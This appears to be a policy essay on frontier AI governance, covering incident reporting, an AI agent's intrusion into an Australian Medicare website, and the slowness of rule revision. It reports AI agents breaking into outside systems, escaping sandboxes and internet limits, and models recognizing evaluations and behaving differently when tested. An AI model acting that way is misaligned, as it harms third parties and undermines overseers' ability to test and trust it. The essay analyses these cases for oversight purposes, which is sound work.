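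Neither side has shown how state safety laws affect the number of dangerous incidents or the speed of AI development. The main reason to leave states some power is to have a backup if the federal government fails. In 2026 the White House kept its testing framework secret and reportedly told the federal testing center to stop publishing its reviews. If states had already lost their authority, California would have had no disclosure law of its own to rely on. A federal floor preserves that backup, so it seems better than the July bill's ban if Congress can define "more protective" clearly.

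### What states have learned from one another

States have mostly learned from one another what can pass. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois used the same template but added audits. Utah's bill resembled New York's, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft in Congress also took many provisions from the state laws.

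States have learned little so far about what works. Illinois copied California's framework requirement before anyone could tell whether it had prevented harm. California's law had been in force for only five months when Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, and California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027.

The usual argument for state experiments also fits frontier AI poorly. If Illinois changes its speed limit, researchers can compare its roads with Indiana's. But if Illinois requires an audit of Anthropic, Anthropic will probably change its practices everywhere, and its customers in Indiana get the same model. Nearly all the laws cover the same few companies, so there is no unaudited group to compare. Researchers could compare developers before and after 2028, but new models and other new rules would arrive at the same time.

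States can still learn how regulation works in practice. Illinois will find out how much an audit costs, whether there are enough qualified auditors, and what developers refuse to show them. New York will find out whether a small office can review frameworks quickly enough for its reviews to make a difference. California could use these findings if Illinois and New York publish them.

### Why governments have not agreed on more

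The think tank Chatham House mainly blames competition between the United States and China for the lack of international rules. The United States is home to many leading developers, so it can regulate them itself and sees little reason to accept limits from abroad. China won't let outsiders inspect confidential model weights and training processes, which makes a strict agreement hard to verify.

The EU has less influence than it hoped. It has few frontier developers, and Chatham House finds that other countries have not copied the EU's AI rules as expected. Pressure from industry and fear of American retaliation have also pushed the EU toward softer regulation. UN bodies often need consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing country will accept.

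Chatham House expects lasting international rules to come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. That may be true of a treaty, but even without one, authorities could let a developer file the same framework and audit report with all of them, while each kept its own power to ask questions and impose penalties. This would only save the developer from preparing the same documents several times. OpenAI went further in 2025 when it asked California to accept a signature on the EU's code as compliance, which would have let the EU's judgment replace the state's.

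## Reporting incidents and revising the rules in time

Authorities can share a developer's reports only if the developer has to write them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by the Australian government. SB 53, the only state frontier safety law then in force, probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, and Australia found out 84 days later.

### What counts as an incident

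New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes a loss of control that injures nobody. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer and copies files, the break-in generally doesn't qualify unless the agent also deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The reporting rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cover the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators could have used the broader definition in the bill's whistleblower chapter, which also covers thefts that cause only a loss of property.

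A definition can also be too broad. If every sandbox escape counted, Anthropic's 1,800 test scenarios for Mythos 5.2 would have produced about 56 reports, all from a sandbox the company had weakened on purpose. A more useful test is whether a model got into someone else's system without permission. That would cover the Australian breach and exclude the sandbox escapes. One of the ideas Governor Newsom gave his experts in September was to extend the reporting duty to more losses of control.

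### Who hears, and how soon

The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions. The EU's code of practice sets four, depending on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
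|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | learns that its model was involved |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
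| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

When New York's reporting period starts may matter as much as its shorter deadline. A developer in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation is over. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the period starts once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

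A short deadline means that early reports will contain mistakes. The EU handles this best, by requiring a quick first report and a fuller one later. Both states let a developer amend its report but don't require it, so an office could receive a few lines within 72 hours and nothing more.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This is reasonable while a reported flaw remains unfixed, but the exemptions continue after the fix. The offices that receive the reports may share them with other government bodies, and New York's must consider telling the attorney general. Neither law requires anyone to tell the victim or other developers. Starting in 2028, New York's legislators will get an anonymized yearly summary like California's.

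The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, fills part of this gap. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing helps because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But it is voluntary, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't belong to the forum, and outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

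### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published its own procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of models misbehaving. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it has no fixed timetable for complex ones.

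OpenAI's plan sets no deadline for reports on cases that affect outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these cases. A complex case may well take months to explain, but the company can tell the victim long before then. A procedure for publishing reports needs a separate, much shorter deadline for warning people whose systems a model has entered.

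The framework is broader than the state laws in that it also covers behavior that hurt nobody. One of the six reports concerns a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public learned of this about eleven months later.

OpenAI had also been deciding for itself what was worth disclosing. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Company officials knew but said nothing, and OpenAI later said the takeover wasn't a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them.

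### What pilots report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

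The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has run the program since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name and phone number. Analysts read it and may call to ask questions. They remove anything that identifies the person, add the account to a public database and, if the danger is urgent, alert the FAA and others who can fix it. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person sent the report within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify and go to investigators. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

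NASA's incident reporting system for pilots works because of several conditions, few of which frontier AI meets. Pilots benefit from reporting, but an AI developer's employee mostly takes a risk by doing so, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has probably made others more cautious. NASA also can't punish anyone, whereas New York's office may send a report to the attorney general, so a developer's lawyers will want to check every word.

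Removing a pilot's name from a report also hides the pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only five to ten developers, a description of the model might be enough to identify the company, and perhaps the team.

Even so, states could copy the division of labor. A body with no power to punish could take confidential reports of near misses from employees and outside evaluators. Developers would have to tell a regulator when outsiders are harmed, and reporting would not give them immunity. New York's new center at Binghamton University has some of the needed expertise, but employees might not trust it because it will also review developers' frameworks with the state's regulator.

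A voluntary reporting system can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to submit. OpenAI gives the same warning about its six reports.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicine. The agent entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and obtained non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

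Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. The breach happened on June 18 in the United States, which was early on June 19 in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a search through old test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10.

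The government's figure of 84 days, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the American date; in Australian time it is 83 days. By the government's count, OpenAI took up to 55 days to learn what had happened and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

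A strict deadline could therefore have removed only about a third of the delay. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on August 12, Australia would have heard after 58 days under New York's 72-hour rule, or after 70 days under California's 15-day rule. To cut the delay further, OpenAI would have had to notice sooner what its agents were doing.

Both state laws would also have sent the report to an American state office, which might have passed it on but didn't have to.

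The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the site offline on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on September 19, nine days after the email.

Officials had reason to be careful, since that inbox also receives hoaxes. They also wanted some secrecy, and the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Governments could avoid some of this delay by giving developers a contact who answers at any hour, and developers could agree to use that contact.

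Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and he said it would support mandatory reporting.

Nine days later his colleague Chris Lehane described a somewhat different practice. After Singapore asked for immediate notice, he said OpenAI contacts an affected organization as soon as it is confident about what it has found. He didn't commit to a timeline, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once, but a two-stage report would satisfy both. OpenAI also explained the delay in August by saying it was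 waiting until it was confident.

In the United States, Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. A group of business leaders has also called for mandatory incident reporting.

### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack took place from July 11 to 13. The company disclosed it publicly on July 16, before anyone had identified the attacker. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

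OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. By August 18 it had announced a two-week pause in the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release. On August 26, 46 days after the attack began, METR and the research group Redwood published their investigation alongside OpenAI's account. The search through old runs, prompted by the report of the attack, also uncovered the Medicare breach.

This case moved faster mainly because Hugging Face, a technology company that monitors its own systems, noticed the incident itself. It also had every reason to warn its users. Services Australia learned of its breach only from OpenAI's email. In the Hugging Face case, the developer could also change its practice without asking a legislature.

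The quick response did not solve the problem. On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, as the Press Trust of India reported, and the company stopped that run. State law didn't change in those ten weeks.

### How long a new rule takes

The time from an incident to a working rule is the sum of five stages:

detection + report + analysis + amendment + compliance.

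The table gives estimates of this for an incident like the Medicare breach, assuming the law required a report. One column is based on a new California statute and the other on a New York regulation.

| Stage | California statute | New York regulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 55 days | 55 days | OpenAI's time in the Medicare case |
| Report | 15 | 3 | Legal deadlines |
| Analysis | 183 | 30 | Average wait for California's yearly summary; an assumption for New York |
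| Amendment | 265 | 120 | SB 53, from introduction to signing; an assumption for New York |
| Compliance | 94 | 30 | SB 53, from signing to taking effect; an assumption for New York |
| Total | 612 days | 238 days | |

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months, or about 122 days. If that continues, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/122) in *t* days. The tasks AI can complete would become about 1.6 times as long during Australia's 84-day wait, almost four times as long during the 238 days a New York regulation might take, and about 32 times as long during the 612 days for a California statute.

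A model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete, and the trend toward longer tasks may not last. California's office could send legislators a report of a serious incident immediately instead of waiting for its yearly summary. Still, when a legislature responds to an incident with a new statute, the models it regulates will usually be several generations newer than the one that caused the incident.

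Replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one would cut the 612 days by only 12, or 2%. The shorter deadline matters a great deal to a victim whose system is still open to attack, but it would hardly change how fast the law improves. Speeding up analysis and amendment would save the most time.

### Ways to change a rule faster

Delegating details to an agency saves the most time. New York's law lets its new office write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including for post-incident information. The office could use this power to demand an account of an incident's causes, which the statute doesn't require. It probably can't widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because the statute sets it. California gave its Office of Emergency Services much less power, mainly to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's. The European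 Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, but the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object.

An agency can also act quickly but order the wrong fix. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on the Boeing 737 MAX. It required airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the plane's software pushed the nose down, but left the software unchanged. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed four months later. An AI agency with few technical staff would be at least as likely to order the wrong fix, and its political superiors could tell it not to act at all.

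Scheduled reviews are another way to revise the rules. California's yearly review covers the definitions that determine which companies must follow the law, but not "critical safety incident", the definition that the events of 2026 most discredited. Starting in 2028, New York's yearly report will include any changes its office recommends, but legislators can ignore both states' recommendations. The EU plans to review its code at least every two years, which is enough time for six doublings at the present rate.

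Legislators can't easily ignore an expiry date, because the law ends unless they renew it. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law has one. But an expiry date also means a useful law can lapse because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, had support in both parties. It still expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. Expiry dates are safer on provisions that restrict regulators, such as the three-year preemption of state laws in June's draft federal bill. If Congress failed to renew that provision, the states would regain their powers.

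The remaining tool is a capability trigger, which applies stricter rules once a model can do something dangerous. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe any criteria that trigger an update, but each developer chooses its own criteria. A trigger also needs a test with a clear result, which Anthropic's biology tests didn't produce. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of missing a trigger, OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous.

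Once someone has detected an incident, it is often easier to verify than a capability. A law could therefore require a review whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission. The United States has a similar process for transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them but can't write rules, and the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. If the Australian government had been given 90 days from when OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, its answer would have been due on December 9. Australia instead set up a taskforce, whose findings will inform legislation planned for 2027.

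## Where feedback is too weak for shared rules to work

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records of what its agent did, and the Australian government could respond once it learned what had happened. Rule-makers would have much less information about some other risks from frontier AI. A shorter reporting deadline doesn't help with a harm that has never happened before, or one that nobody can connect to a model.

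### Why rule-makers may learn nothing

Seven things can weaken feedback. Four of them are familiar from other fields:

- The event is too rare. A rule against something that happens once a century can look successful for decades even if it does nothing.
- The harm appears late. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that exposed passwords and encryption keys, was in released versions for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Flaws in code that AI writes today could stay hidden as long, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that wrote them.
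- The use is hidden inside the developer. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare site during an internal test, so no customer could notice and complain.
- Nobody can trace the harm. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI named a suspect seven years later, but a panel of scientists concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If an attacker got help from a downloaded AI model, its developer would have no record of the conversation.

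The other three causes are tests that have become too easy for models, models that act differently when tested, and damage that nobody can undo. There is recent evidence of all three.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test for a dangerous ability stops giving useful feedback once every new model passes it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, covers the dangerous-capability tests required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. One test had a threshold of a 100-fold speedup on a computing task. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that an experimental setup reached a 427-fold speedup, and that Anthropic's judgment about the model's autonomy then rested mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company.

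In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz argues that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has that property or find better tests. He thinks Anthropic instead proceeded "on the basis of vibes". Anthropic has a partial defense, since a quick test can be much easier than the dangerous task it stands for. But then a regulator can no longer tell from a pass whether the model is dangerous.

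### Models that recognize tests

A test is also poor feedback if the model behaves better during it than in ordinary use, which it can do only if it can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

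Part of the score reflects writing style, because every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues partly correct for this. They measured only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, which doesn't show that it would do so unprompted or change its behavior.

Evidence is mixed on how suspicion of being tested affects a model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced less suspicion, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models, in which adding or removing stated suspicion had at most small effects on the answers. It also cites an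 experiment in which the effect differed in size and direction across models. Evaluators therefore can't correct for suspicion by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside group declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. The LessWrong critique identifies the group as Apollo Research and the model as the one in Anthropic's system card.

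There may be a technical remedy for models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An outside evaluator can make this adjustment only if the developer gives it access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs to know that the adjustment worked, which is harder when nobody deliberately trained the model to behave differently during tests.

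### Damage that nobody can undo

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. Z.ai could publish a warning or a safer version of its open-weight model GLM-5.3, but the copies people have already downloaded would keep working.

A developer that gives a model's weights only to approved users can still lose control of them. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but it could not retrieve all of them. Theft of a closed model's weights would cause the same problem. Feedback may then arrive quickly and clearly, but the rule-maker can use it only for later models.

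### What a record of safe releases proves

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models without a catastrophe. This sounds reassuring, but it says little about a small risk.

Let *p* be the chance that a release causes a catastrophe, and assume for now that it is the same for every release and that releases don't affect one another. The chance of *n* safe releases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 5%:

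(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 20 safe releases, the upper bound on the risk per release is about 15% (13.9% without the approximation). The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a risk of about one in seven. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% would take 3,000 safe releases, or 150 years at 20 releases a year.

Even this is too optimistic in some cases, because it assumes that releases are alike. GPT-6 Astra crossed a cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI's earlier models had not, so their safety record is weak evidence of what attackers could do with it. If only the last four releases are similar enough to count, the upper bound rises to 53%. A release from last month also hasn't been out long enough for late harms to appear.

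The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because developers may have improved their safeguards and made the next release safer than the record suggests. Engineers can also know, without waiting for thousands of releases, that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm. The calculation shows only that an absence of disasters can't replace evidence about safeguards and capabilities.

### Cooperation near an unknown threshold

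Even without feedback, developers might hold back if they feared a catastrophe enough. Economists and psychologists have tested a version of this idea in games about climate change, where a group loses heavily if it does too little to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum, usually €15. Before buying, the students announced a target and their own pledges, but neither was binding.

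When students knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Knowing exactly how large the loss would be made no significant difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to collapse. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the group's total is already somewhere in a range of *R* possible thresholds, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, which is worth 15/*R* euros to the buyer. The chip is therefore worth buying only if

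15/*R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

A range of 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is not. The results, from 500 students in 50 groups, fit this well. Four of ten groups made themselves completely safe with the range of 145 to 155, and none did with any of the three wider ranges. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% with the widest range. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the first paper exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups.

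The students in these games made one decision each, whereas developers can adjust as evidence comes in. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) instead gave 40 groups of six people ten rounds to contribute. Each player started with $40 and could pay in up to $4 a round. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of the money they had left.

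Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range got an unexpected warning that narrowed it to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, studied 750 people in groups of five. Players also learned from its warnings that the threshold was higher than they had thought, so reaching it would take about three-quarters of their money.

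| Game | Known threshold | Wide range | Narrower range | Narrowest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 8 of 10 groups succeeded | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ten rounds, warning halfway | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Ten rounds, warning of a higher threshold | 16 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

A group succeeded if it reached the top of the range in the first row, or the middle in the other two. With only ten groups per version, the precise warning's apparent benefit in the second row, seven successes against three, could easily be chance. Only two of the ten groups that got this warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although doing so would have cost them on average less than $2 more per person. In the third row, the warnings made people contribute more but didn't significantly raise the success rate.

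All these players knew what kind of disaster they faced. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, used a game in which players don't know which random events are possible. In the game, Port of Mars, five students run a settlement on Mars whose shared infrastructure starts at 100 points and loses 25 each round. They divide their time between repairing it and earning points for themselves, while random events such as dust storms do further damage.

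Of 41 groups, 15 survived. The researchers then excluded eight groups in which software had replaced a player who dropped out. In the remaining 33, members of surviving groups scored somewhat higher on a test of concern for others, and those groups chatted about 10% more per round. Being cautious or patient made no detectable difference. Every group faced unknown events, so the experiment can't show how much harm those events did. The extra chat may have been a result of cooperation rather than its cause.

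### What the games say about AI developers

These games had groups of five to ten players, about the size of the American frontier industry, so they are a closer match than most research on large populations. But the players were students with a few euros at stake, and how often they cooperated is a poor guide to how often companies with billions at stake would. The players also had equal resources, while one developer may be well ahead of the rest, and they couldn't win customers by contributing less, as a developer might.

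Two other differences probably make the AI problem harder. Players who missed the threshold lost their own money, whereas much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on outsiders. Players also knew the range in which the threshold lay, but nobody has a credible range for when a model becomes catastrophically dangerous. There may be no single threshold, since the danger also depends on safeguards and on who has access.

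Developers have some advantages over the students in the threshold games. They deal with one another for years, and governments can punish a company that breaks its word.

The most useful finding for AI is that uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered much less than uncertainty about where the danger began. Evidence that a catastrophe would be terrible may therefore do little to restrain developers who can't tell how close they are to one. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests did not persuade governments or competitors to act, which is consistent with this.

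### Feedback on four risks

The strength of feedback varies a great deal among the risks that frontier rules cover. These ratings are rough judgments.

| Risk | How often it happens | Tracing it to a model | Repairing the damage | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by AI agents | Often | Usually possible from the developer's logs | Usually possible | Fairly strong |
| Cyber misuse | Attacks are common, but AI's role is often unclear | Possible with closed models, hard with downloaded ones | Often possible, except for stolen data | Moderate |
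| Biological weapons | No publicly known mass-casualty attack with AI help | Hard | Impossible for deaths | Very weak |
| Loss of human control | Small escapes happen; no large one is known | Hard if the model hides what it did | Possible for small escapes, perhaps not for a large one | Moderate for small escapes, very weak for large ones |

When an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer usually complains and the agent's actions are usually logged, so the developer can find the cause and test a fix. Shared rules can improve through such errors, provided the developer notices them and tells any outsiders they affect.

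The victim of a cyberattack carried out with AI may see the attack but not know which model was used. The developer of a closed model can search its records for the same code or target. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, investigators may never learn which one. Rule-makers might then see attacks increase without knowing which safeguard failed.

Nearly all the causes of weak feedback apply to biological weapons. Attacks are rare and hard to trace, and the damage is permanent. Testing is the main substitute for watching real events, but Anthropic's biology tests have been inconclusive.

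Loss of control is difficult to rate because small failures may be a poor guide to large ones. Engineers can study the more than 80 losses of control that California cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But a more capable model might recognize a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to escape control, so its good record would be least informative when the danger was greatest.

### What could take the place of feedback

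A rule-maker that can't wait to learn from events has to rely on evidence gathered beforehand or on restrictions that need little evidence, though both options require some knowledge.

**Approval before release** puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she thought the company's safety data were inadequate. She did not yet know that it caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children elsewhere. An AI agency could likewise refuse a model without knowing how it might cause harm. But unless it knew what evidence was enough, it could only refuse everything or rely on instinct. Thalidomide's effects in other countries also showed that Kelsey was right, whereas if regulators everywhere block an AI model, nobody finds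 out whether it was dangerous.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes a similar argument, based on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the new one. The assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals that conflict with Anthropic's. According to METR's review (2026), the report also claims that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that monitoring and the model's limitations make ambitious harmful action very difficult.

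This format helps a reviewer see which claims the argument depends on most. If the model could hide its goals, a search that found none would prove little, and the argument would have to rely more on monitoring. Apollo could not assess this same model because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

People can also write a safety case as paperwork for a conclusion they have already reached. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, after its safety case had missed the fire hazard. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. To avoid this, a reviewer needs enough expertise and access to look for evidence the developer left out.

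**Near-miss reports** give engineers more events to study, but counting them doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. If 80 losses of control have occurred without a catastrophe, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of about 3.7% on the chance that any one such incident leads to one. At that upper bound, another 80 incidents of the same kind would produce about three catastrophes on average. The reports become useful when engineers can identify what stopped each incident from getting worse and check whether that barrier would hold against a stronger model.

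**Liability and insurance** let the developer decide which precautions are worthwhile, because the developer pays if they fail. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for some uses. This approach suits errors made by AI agents, where victims can usually identify the developer, but it does little when nobody can trace the harm to its source.

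An insurer also has to estimate the risk. If a policy pays $10 billion when a release causes a catastrophe, the expected payment is $10 million at a risk of 0.1% and $1.5 billion at 15%. A record of 20 safe releases is consistent with both risk levels, which is why LawAI's report calls for new actuarial methods.

A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth. The report therefore proposes expanding punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. For example, a court could charge a developer after a small accident for the larger disaster it had risked, but the court would have to estimate how likely that disaster was. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, so a minor break-in could support only a modest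 award.

**Fixed limits** forbid something, such as connecting a model to the internet during training or using more than a set amount of compute. Officials can apply them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but they need a limit that corresponds to the danger and a way to detect violations. Compute is easy to measure, but Kimi K2.5 showed that it is an imperfect indicator of danger.

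Researchers may never locate the point at which AI becomes dangerous. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that similarly deep uncertainty makes climate tipping points ineffective for triggering action or setting goals. The threshold games suggest that a fixed legal limit could also help by giving everyone a known number, even if officials choose it somewhat arbitrarily. This would work only if crossing the limit reliably brought a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for the climate and cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries that stay out of the treaty.

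### When precaution preserves a mistake

One objection to any strict precaution is that it can prevent people from discovering that it is wrong. In 1985, early in the AIDS epidemic, the FDA told blood banks to permanently turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977. HIV tests later became much better, but the lifetime ban lasted until 2015. American blood banks could learn little about the risk from these donors because it excluded them.

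A mistaken AI rule could also do harm. If it keeps software maintainers from using the best models, they will repair fewer flaws. If it delays a useful medical model, patients may die whom the model could have saved. These losses would be hard to trace to the rule, so officials might face little pressure to change it.

A government can lift a limit later but can't reverse a catastrophe. That justifies a precaution at the start, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know when to lift the limit. Blood donation rules changed partly because Australia had moved to a one-year waiting period and a 2010 study there found no significant increase in infected donations. AI regulators have less room for comparisons between countries, because a country that allowed a dangerous model could also expose its neighbors.

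Developers and regulators can still gather evidence on a smaller scale. A limit could allow tests in isolated computer systems and supervised use by a few organizations, with the results going to someone who has no stake in keeping the limit. The NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines after experiments of this kind. If the danger is irreversible, an automatic expiry date would be reckless, but the law could require officials to decide publicly by a set date whether to keep the limit, which would stay in force until they did.

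The objection is strongest against restrictions on ordinary agent errors, because developers can learn from those errors and the harm is tolerable. It is much weaker against limits on help with biological weapons, because an epidemic might be what shows that a rule was too loose.
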